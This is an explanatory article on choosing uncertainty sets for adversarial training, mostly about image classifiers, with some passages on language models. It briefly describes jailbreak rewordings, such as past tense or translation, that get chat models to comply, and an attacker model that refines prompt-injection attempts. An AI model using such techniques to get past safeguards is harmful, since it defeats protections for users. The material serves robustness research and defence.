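# Choosing and relaxing the uncertainty set for worst-case training of AI systems

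## What is an uncertainty set, and what does worst-case training do with it?

Worst-case training is a family of methods for making an AI system behave well on the worst member of a chosen collection of inputs, called the uncertainty set, and not only on typical inputs. For example, engineers might train an image classifier to name a photograph correctly under every pixel change too small for a person to notice, or train a chatbot to give a harmless answer to every rewording of a dangerous request. They choose the set before training starts, and this choice largely determines which failures training can remove. Papers also call the set a perturbation set or a threat model.

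The idea of an uncertainty set comes from robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics that deals with decisions that must hold up when some of the data are unknown, such as how much stock to order when demand may lie anywhere in a range. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) dates the first published study to 1973. It explains that the user specifies the uncertainty set, and the decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the actual data fall inside it. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) applied the term to neural networks and explained that a set is needed because no solution would do well if the data could change in any way.

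### The objective

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. It turns an input x into an output, such as a label for an image or a reply to a prompt. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how bad that output is when the desired output is y. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters until the average loss over a collection of examples is low. The average can be low even when the loss on some inputs is very high. For example, highly accurate image classifiers mislabel pictures after changes that people can barely see.

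Worst-case training replaces the loss on each example with the largest loss anywhere in a set U(x) around it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in U(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

For each example x, the maximum is the model's loss on the member x′ of U(x) where it does worst. The expectation E averages these worst losses over the data D, and training looks for the parameters that make this average smallest. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave this min-max objective its standard form for neural networks and traced such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald. If the objective is close to zero, almost no change within the set will fool the model on data like D, but this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the set.

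The most familiar uncertainty set is a norm ball, U(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}, which contains every point within a fixed radius ε of the original input x. The bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a difference. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change in any one coordinate, so a radius of 8 lets every pixel of an image move by up to 8 brightness levels at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The choice of norm affects what the worst member of the set looks like. Shaham and colleagues point out that the steepest step within an ℓ∞ ball changes every coordinate by the same amount, while the steepest step within an ℓ1 ball changes only one coordinate or a few.

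### One round of training

Finding the exact inner maximum is out of reach for a large network, so training relies on an adversary: a search procedure, or sometimes a second model, that looks for the worst member of the set. Worst-case training that works this way goes by the name of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues used a search by gradient steps. One of their two test cases was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8. A round of training goes like this:

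1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels, and hold the model's parameters fixed.
2. Move each image to a random point in its ball.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss. Shift every pixel by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than 8 levels from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
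5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has taken seven steps.
6. Now hold the altered images fixed, keep their original labels, and change the parameters a little so that the loss on the altered images falls.

Steps 3 and 4 together are the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{U(x)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the set. A pixel that began at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. Seven steps of 2 add up to 14 levels, enough to leave the ball, hence the projection. The next round starts from changed parameters, so the adversary has to search afresh.

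Step 6 treats the worst point found as fixed, although it would change if the parameters changed. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the search has found a true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, yet Mądry and colleagues saw the worst-case loss fall steadily during training. The search also slows training. Shaham and colleagues, whose adversary took a single step, expected training time to double. By the same reasoning, training with a seven-step search takes about eight times as long as ordinary training.

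Worst-case training partly worked on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the network reached 95.2% accuracy. After worst-case training, it correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% of images that a 20-step search had altered. Results have since improved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined a catalogue in which the most robust model at the same radius reaches 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks.

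Worst-case training can fail because the uncertainty set is poorly chosen or because the search within it is weak. The adversary returns the worst point it finds, but the set may contain another point with a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient searches would find nothing much worse, though it cannot rule out an isolated bad point. They also trained networks at a large radius against an adversary that took one big step. Although the ball was the same as for the multi-step search, training used only a few of its points. The networks fitted the narrow class of images that a single step produces and had no robustness to the multi-step search.

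Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so some adversaries for language models work by trial and error. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, and used it in adversarial training to try to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red sends a prompt, reads the response and adjusts its next attempt, dropping attacks that fail and building on those that work.

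### What the set may hold

U(x) does not have to be a norm ball. *MIXAT* (2025), a paper on training language models, uses the same min-max objective with different sets. The set can be all rewordings of a prompt. It can also be the prompt followed by any string of a fixed number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Or it can be a norm ball around the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that the model first converts the tokens into.

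Other methods search over something other than concrete inputs. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, perturb latent states, which are the vectors of activations at a hidden layer. Zhang and Birrell (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, take the worst case over probability distributions close to the training data. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that credits the idea to the researcher Paul Christiano, proposes pseudo-inputs, with which an adversary can describe a situation without producing a concrete input that fits the description.

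The term "realizable" helps in comparing uncertainty sets. An input is realizable if the system could receive it in use. In malware detection, *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) uses the word only for attacks that someone can build into a malicious program while preserving the program's function. Changes made directly to the list of numbers a detector uses to represent the program may not qualify, because the altered list may not correspond to any working program.

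What counts as realizable depends on who supplies the inputs. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sort attackers by what they are free to do. The most restricted attackers can make only changes that no person could detect. Others can make any change that preserves the content, submit any input that looks unsuspicious, or submit any input that carries some required content. The least restricted can submit anything. One example in the paper is a person streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will tolerate cropping or a wide border, so these large, obvious changes are realizable even though they lie far outside any small norm ball around the original frames.

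Coverage is the share of real failures that the set contains. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, describe chat models that may refuse an elaborate, optimized attack but comply when a user puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. These rewordings are realizable, but the uncertainty sets used in training did not contain them. Hu and colleagues attribute this more to the training examples than to the search around each one. The objective counts only points in the sets around the training examples, so a sparse collection of examples gives poor coverage however thoroughly the adversary searches near each one.

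A relaxation replaces a set that is hard to search with one that is easier to search but may contain members that no real input can produce. For example, gradient steps work in a ball around embeddings but not on text, though *MIXAT* notes that most of the perturbed embeddings correspond to no string of tokens. Casper and colleagues likewise observe that real inputs cannot produce all latent states.

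If the new set provably contains every member of the original, it is an outer relaxation, and a simple inequality applies. Write V(x) for the larger set. Whenever U(x) ⊆ V(x),

$$\max_{x' \in U(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in V(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

Because V contains every member of U, a low worst-case loss on V guarantees a low worst-case loss on U. A high loss on V may come from a member that cannot occur, so it doesn't show that the worst-case loss on U is high. Many relaxations in use are not outer relaxations, because they leave out some members of U. For example, a small ball around a prompt's embeddings leaves out most rewordings of that prompt, so a low loss over the ball doesn't guarantee a low loss on those rewordings.

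### Two demands on the same set

The loss must express what counts as a failure, and "robustness" can mean two different requirements. In classification, the model's output must equal the label y for every x′ in the uncertainty set U(x). In chat safety, the model's reply must be harmless for every prompt x′. Hu and colleagues call the first requirement label invariance and the second output safety. For output safety, they treat prompts as triggers for bad replies, and a perturbation need not preserve the prompt's meaning.

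Label invariance makes sense only close to x, because the right answer changes with the input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, since the label ought to change. Researchers therefore draw a ball around each image as a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". If the ball is too large, the requirement becomes impossible to meet. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who can change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture a uniform grey. The same grey picture then lies in the ball around every cat picture and every dog picture, so a classifier would have to give it both labels.

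Output safety is not defined relative to a starting point. A model should never produce harmful text, whatever the input, so Rando and colleagues find no meaningful bound to place on the attacker, and they report that researchers almost always leave the space of attacks unbounded. Hu and colleagues set the radius of their embedding ball to infinity, so only the number of search steps limits the adversary. The safety requirement can still be met for every input, because a refusal is always harmless. But a model that refuses everything meets it perfectly, so training has to include something that discourages needless refusals. The *MIXAT* loss lowers the probability of harmful replies to attacked prompts, raises the probability of safe ones, and has a separate term for good answers to ordinary requests.

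An attack's success is also harder to measure than it is for labels. The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw the unwanted behaviour from the model, but someone has to decide what counts as unwanted. Rando and colleagues mention a prompt that contains a harmful text and only asks the model to repeat it, so the reply is harmful even though the attack reveals no new weakness.

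*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* narrows the second demand to what it calls acceptable behaviour, which is any behaviour that avoids the failures that must never happen. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. The hope is that a model can meet this modest demand over a very wide set without its ordinary task becoming much harder.

### A worked example

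Suppose a developer must choose between three models, A, B and C, and knows the loss of each on three inputs: a typical request, the same request with a misspelling, and an input that can never reach the system. The numbers are invented. The last three columns give each model's worst loss over three possible uncertainty sets, with the lowest in bold.

| Model | Typical | Misspelled | Impossible | Worst: typical only | Worst: typical and misspelled | Worst: all three |
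|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 2 | **1** | 9 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2 | **3** | 9 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

With only the typical input in the set, the developer picks A, which fails badly when a user mistypes. Adding the misspelled input makes B the best choice, although its loss on typical requests is one point higher than A's. Adding the impossible input as well makes C the best choice, even though C beats B only on that input, which no user will ever send. On the two inputs that can occur, C has a loss of 5 on each, while B has losses of 2 and 3.

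The impossible input is harmful here because B does very badly on it. If B's loss there were 4 instead of 9, B's worst loss over all three inputs would be 4, and the developer would still choose B. An unrealizable member of the uncertainty set is therefore harmful only when doing well on it conflicts with doing well on inputs that do occur.

The same difficulty arose in robust optimization with sets that contain the full range of every uncertain quantity. Such a set is the safest choice, but Gorissen and colleagues note that the quantities are unlikely to all take their worst values together, and users turn to smaller sets when the full one proves too pessimistic. Their procedure for practitioners ends with reconsidering the set if the solution is too conservative. In the example, that means removing the impossible input, which brings back B.

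## What does a set that is too small or too large cost?

Adding members to an uncertainty set can only raise the best worst-case loss that any model achieves, or leave it where it was. In the example of the three models, it rose from 1 to 3 to 5 as the set grew. To see that this always holds, write R_U(θ) for the worst-case loss of the model θ, averaged over the data, and suppose that V(x) contains U(x) for every x. Let θ_V be the model that does best on the larger sets. Then

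$$\min_{\theta} R_U(\theta) \;\le\; R_U(\theta_V) \;\le\; R_V(\theta_V) \;=\; \min_{\theta} R_V(\theta)$$

The first inequality holds because a minimum is never higher than the value for one particular model. The second is the inequality for outer relaxations, averaged over the data. The best loss may stay the same. For example, adding the impossible input would not change it if B's loss on that input were 3 or less.

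### Two classes on a line

Suppose each input is a single number. Half of the examples are at 0 with label A, and the other half are at 1 with label B. With a radius of 0.4, the uncertainty sets run from −0.4 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1.4. A classifier that switches from A to B at 0.5 labels every point in both sets correctly.

With a radius of 0.6, the sets run from −0.6 to 0.6 and from 0.4 to 1.6, so they overlap between 0.4 and 0.6. The input 0.5 belongs to both. Any label a classifier gives it is wrong for one of the two classes, so no classifier can be right in the worst case on more than half of the examples. The sets start to overlap like this once the radius passes 0.5, which is half the distance between the classes.

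The objective also stops telling good classifiers from useless ones. Say the classifier gives B a probability q at the input 0.5, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right label. The average worst-case loss is then at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(-\ln(1-q)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(-\ln q\big) \;\ge\; \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

A classifier that assigns 50% to A and 50% to B for every input reaches this minimum worst-case loss. So does a classifier that assigns 100% to A below 0.4, 100% to B above 0.6 and 50% to each in between, even though it gets every real example right and the first classifier does no better than chance.

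If the radius is too small, training can leave the boundary too close to some of the training examples. With a radius of 0.1, a boundary at 0.15 satisfies the objective, but the model then labels the input 0.2 as B even though it is four times closer to A. Real networks have the same weakness. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had trained with an ℓ∞ radius of 8 brightness levels. It classified 46.47% of the images correctly when the attack could use 8 levels, 12.33% at 16 levels and 0.22% at 32. Other kinds of attack may also fool the network.

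The overlap problem arises when training for label invariance, whereas an oversized set in training for output safety is more likely to make the model refuse harmless requests.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

When sets around examples with different labels overlap, the problem is detectable because the worst-case loss on the training data stays high. But a ball can be too large even when this loss is low. Datasets are sparse, so the ball around a picture of a 3 may contain pictures that any person would read as a 5, even if no 5 in the dataset is nearby. Training then teaches the classifier to label those pictures "3".

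Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied invariance-based errors in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. An input x′ is an invariance-based error if it lies within the radius around x and the classifier gives both inputs the same label, but people give them different labels. The familiar kind of adversarial example is a sensitivity-based error, where the classifier changes its label although the true label stays the same.

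They argue that no choice of radius prevents both kinds of error, because norms are a poor measure of what people see. In one of their examples, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is a change of size 19 in the ℓ2 norm, yet random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier trained to keep its label constant within a ball of radius 19 has to call the pineapple a goldfinch, but with a smaller ball, training no longer covers the noise. A distance that always ranked images as people do would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image by looking up its nearest labelled neighbour.

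The experiment used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the test digit within the allowed radius, using that training digit as a guide. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

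At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of its digits and the hand edits on 26%. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the hand edits on 88%. All the labellers agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

Tramèr and colleagues next measured how often classifiers agreed with the people's new labels, using only the digits whose label had changed. At radius 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the people on 33% of these digits, while a network adversarially trained at that radius agreed on none. Larger training radii led to less agreement, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed less often than one without adversarial training.

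One network is mathematically proven to keep the correct label on 87% of MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it covers only the original labels, many of which no longer fit the altered digits.

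Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such a network can do well on ordinary test digits by using features that predict the label within the dataset but don't define it. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel barely affect it, though people don't recognise an 8 that way. Adding small rotations and shifts to the adversary's options made such features less useful, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often, though still less often than an ordinary network did.

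MNIST is an extreme case because a radius of 0.4 is close to the 0.5 at which an adversary can turn any digit uniformly grey. The usual radius for colour photographs is about 0.03 on the same scale. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at large radii.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Worst-case training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.20% at a radius of 0 to 89.64% at 2 levels, 86.54% at 4 and 79.57% at 8. They argued that this loss may be unavoidable and constructed a task in which it provably is.

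In this task the label y is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is a random draw from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches y only about 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y more than 99% of the time.

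An adversary that can change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average then points to the wrong label more than 99% of the time, while the strong feature is hardly affected. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the adversary. To beat 95% on unaltered inputs, a classifier must let the weak features overrule the strong one in the 5% of cases where the strong one is wrong. The adversary can then make the weak features overrule it in the other 95% of cases, which are 19 times as common. This leads to the theorem that a classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ against this adversary. For example, a classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19% against the adversary. More training data doesn't help, because the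 limit comes from the data distribution itself.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image datasets don't look like this. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest such distance is 0.212, or about 54 brightness levels. Balls with a radius of 8 levels don't overlap if their centres are more than 16 levels apart. Of the four datasets they examined, SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, had the smallest separation, about 24 levels with three faulty images excluded.

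They also proved the general version of the example on the line. If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that labels each input by the nearest class is right on every point within r of the data. An image that has moved by at most r is within r of its own class and at least r from every other. The theorem doesn't apply to the constructed task, whose classes overlap because bell curves extend forever.

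The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that training fails to find a perfect classifier, if one exists, because the networks fit the training images but generalise poorly. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.51% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. Adding dropout to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that weighs ordinary accuracy against stability within the ball, raised accuracy on attacked test images from 48.58% to 52.32% without lowering ordinary accuracy.

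The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Tsipras and colleagues proved that some tasks force a trade-off, but their falling CIFAR-10 accuracies show only that their training method lowered accuracy, not that every method must. With few MNIST digits to train on, they found that worst-case training improved ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues showed that the CIFAR-10 images don't force a trade-off at the usual radius. They did not show that a practical method can learn the ideal classifier from a limited number of images, and they acknowledge that their distances describe only the images in the datasets, not every image the same source could produce.

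Later results support the view that much of the lost accuracy comes from limited data and imperfect methods. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues. Its network was larger, and most of its 500 million training images came from a generative model. Both accuracies rose, which would be surprising if a fixed trade-off were already limiting them.

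Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8, the robust models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the gap was 17.47 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of any design.

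### Attacked images that people get wrong too

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) produced the most robust model, with 75.28% accuracy under attack, by modifying a network after adversarial training (*MeanSparse*). Whenever a hidden activation is close to its average value, the modified network replaces it with the average, which removes small variations that an attack could exploit. This raised the CIFAR-10 record from the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues. The same technique set records of 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

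Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far such scores could rise. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. For training images of perfect quality it reads

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants that the fit determines. The first two terms shrink as networks and datasets grow, but E remains. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

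To explain this limit, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which the attack had fooled their best network. Three researchers and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a clear picture of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed nothing recognisable.

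If the human labellers would also have been right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on all the attacked images would be 90.46%. Without the invalid images, it would be 96.46%, compared with 79.49% for the network. The 90.46% figure is very close to the plateau that the formula predicts, but that may be partly luck. The study had only three human labellers, all insiders, and the attack targeted the network, not them.

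Each invalid image lies within 8 levels of its original, even though Yang and colleagues found that the closest training images of different classes are 54 levels apart. Their measurements therefore don't establish that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. A classifier might still score 100% on this benchmark, as their theorem allows, but it would have to keep calling an image a horse after the attack had turned it into something else. Raising the score on such images would mean making more invariance-based errors. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that account for validity. They also have preliminary evidence that the attacks used in training produce invalid images, which would make some of the training labels wrong.

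### A radius for each example

A single radius can be too large for one image and too small for another. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) points out that some examples naturally lie close to the border between two classes, so requiring the same radius everywhere isn't sensible. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) gives each example its own region, made up of the points closer to it than to any point with the opposite label. In the example on the line, A's region would end at 0.5 and B's would begin there. These regions never require conflicting labels for the same point, so a classifier can be robust over them without losing accuracy. However, drawing them exactly requires knowing where the classes lie.

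Ding and colleagues developed a practical version, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training. It uses the margin of an example, the length of the shortest change that makes the current model misclassify it. Training tries to increase every margin up to a cap. For each batch of images, it works as follows:

1. Separate the images that the model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
2. For each correctly classified image, run a gradient search with the radius stored for that image from the last time.
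3. Move back and forth along the direction found, to locate the point where the model's answer changes. Store the distance to that point as the image's new radius.
4. If the distance is below the cap, add the boundary point to the training batch with the image's original label.
5. Update the model on these boundary points and on the unaltered images.

Lowering the loss at the boundary point nearest a training example pushes the boundary away from that example. If a fixed radius is larger than the example's margin, the worst point lies beyond the boundary, and lowering the loss there may not move the boundary in the right direction. Ding and colleagues saw this in an experiment with ℓ2 balls. After training with a fixed radius of 2.5, 37.8% of a sample of training images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after max-margin adversarial (MMA) training.

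The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ attacks, as percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Training method | Unaltered | Attack at 8 levels | Attack at 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 8 | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 |
| Fixed radius 16 | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 |
| Fixed radius 24 | 10.90 | 10.34 | 10.00 |
| Radius growing from 0 to 24 | 58.36 | 41.13 | 23.76 |
| MMA with a cap of 32 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 18.91 |
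| TRADES | 84.92 | 52.92 | 18.23 |

At a fixed radius of 24, the network does little better than guessing among ten classes. The training balls don't overlap, since two radii of 24 add up to 48 levels and the closest pair is 54 apart, so overlap can't explain the collapse. A network also reached 58.36% accuracy when the radius started at 0 and grew to 24 over the first part of training. The training procedure therefore caused the collapse, which shows that a large set can ruin a model even when a good solution exists. MMA training avoided the collapse with the radius capped at 32, because each image's radius stayed close to what the model could already handle.

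MMA training still requires choosing a set, because someone has to pick the cap. The results depend less on the cap than on a fixed radius. Lowering it from 32 to 12 raised ordinary accuracy only from 84.36% to 88.59%. The search finds the shortest change only approximately, so a stored radius may be too long. TRADES, which keeps one radius for all images, did clearly better than MMA training against attacks of 8 levels and about equally well at 16.

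The most serious limit of MMA training is that it measures the distance to the model's own boundary. Invariance-based errors depend on the distance at which the true label changes, and the procedure has no information about that. If the model wrongly classifies a region as "horse", the margin of a nearby horse picture includes that region, and training may extend it further until the margin reaches the cap.

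## Does robustness over one set carry over to failures outside it?

A model can be robust over its uncertainty set and still fail on changes outside it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel. The network classified 71.0% of test images correctly when an attacker made such changes, but 8.7% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between such a change and a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to 3 pixels.

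Image classifiers are the best systems for measuring how far robustness carries over, because every test image has a known label and researchers can write many different attacks. A common measure is union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack on a list. It can't be higher than the model's accuracy under the most effective attack on that list.

### When two kinds of robustness conflict

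In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, a small ℓ∞ change can reverse the average of the 10,000 weak features but hardly affects the strong one. An ℓ1 adversary can switch the strong feature from +1 to −1 with a total change of 2, but it would need about 300 to cancel the weak features. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ adversary and fails against the ℓ1 adversary, and the reverse is true of a classifier that relies on the weak features.

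Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier escapes this conflict. Averaged over the two attacks, the error rate is at least 50%, which is no better than giving every input the same label. To see why, compare two groups of attacked inputs:

- Inputs with label +1 whose strong feature the ℓ1 adversary has flipped. The strong feature now points to −1 in 95% of cases, and the weak features point to +1.
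- Inputs with label −1 whose weak features the ℓ∞ adversary has shifted. Here too the strong feature points to −1 in 95% of cases, and the weak features point to +1.

The two groups have the same distribution but different labels, so a classifier's accuracies on them add up to 100%. The same holds with the labels swapped. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs of attacks mutually exclusive. They proved a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ changes paired with small rotations and shifts, because the rotations and shifts can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

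On real images, the conflict is milder. Separate CIFAR-10 networks reached 71.0% against an ℓ∞ attack and 66.2% against an ℓ1 attack, so a single network could at best reach 66.2% against both. Tramèr and Boneh's best single network reached 61.1%. On MNIST with ℓ∞ changes and rotations, the best network reached 83.8%, where the corresponding limit was 91.4%. The CIFAR-10 networks resisted both attacks on every training image, so their accuracy fell short only on new images. As with accuracy on unaltered images, this suggests that the networks generalise poorly, and is not evidence that the images themselves force a conflict.

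The worst result came from MNIST networks trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, which reached only about 50% accuracy under attack, partly because the search for attacks during training was weak. The networks learned to ignore pixels below a brightness threshold, which defeats small ℓ∞ changes because most MNIST pixels are black. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so a gradient search has no direction to move in. This problem, known as gradient masking, meant that training recorded low losses even though successful attacks existed. Searches that don't use gradients found those attacks.

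### Training on several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training against several attacks. The "max" strategy runs every attack on each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The "avg" strategy trains on all of them. In principle, the first is right for union accuracy, because the worst point in a union is the worst of the separate worst points:

$$\max_{x' \in U_1 \cup U_2} L(\theta, x', y) = \max\Big(\max_{x' \in U_1} L(\theta, x', y),\; \max_{x' \in U_2} L(\theta, x', y)\Big)$$

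This assumes that each search finds its true maximum. Both strategies also multiply the cost of the search by the number of attacks.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate searches with a single one, multi steepest descent:

1. From the current altered image, take one step in the steepest direction for each norm, and project each result back into that norm's ball.
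2. Compute the loss at each of these points and keep the point with the highest loss.
3. Repeat from there.

The search can switch between norms at every step, so it can reach points that three separate searches would miss. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly. The radii are 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
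|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Max | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Avg | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

The max strategy did worse than the avg strategy here, even though it has the right objective, but it did better on MNIST. It was also hard to tune. On MNIST, only 10% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried gave it more than 40% union accuracy, while about 40% of the settings for multi steepest descent gave more than 50%. The training method therefore caused much of the apparent conflict between norms. The final network's accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks was less than 3 points below that of the network trained on those attacks alone.

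Robustness to several norms at once remains difficult to achieve on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a network that sends each input to specialised subnetworks, and reports 39.65% union accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 35.84% for multi steepest descent. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 18.23% and 15.21%. Testing a model only on the norm it was trained for overstates its robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from a public catalogue and found that their worst accuracy over several norms was on average 23.5 percentage points below their ℓ∞ accuracy. Models trained on ℓ∞ changes were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

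A union also leaves out mixtures, such as half the allowed pixel change combined with half the allowed rotation. Tramèr and Boneh found that such mixtures lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network from 65.7% to 56.0%, and that of an MNIST network from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. They also proved that for linear classifiers such a mixture of norms is no stronger than the union. Developers of language models must also choose between a union and a larger set that includes mixtures.

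### Attacks that training never saw

All of these methods assume that developers can list the attacks in advance. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues tested what happens when developers can't. They trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100 and kept six attacks for testing, including simulated fog and snow, and changes to the compressed form of the image. The score for each attack compares a network's accuracy with that of a network trained on that attack, and 100 means the two are equally accurate.

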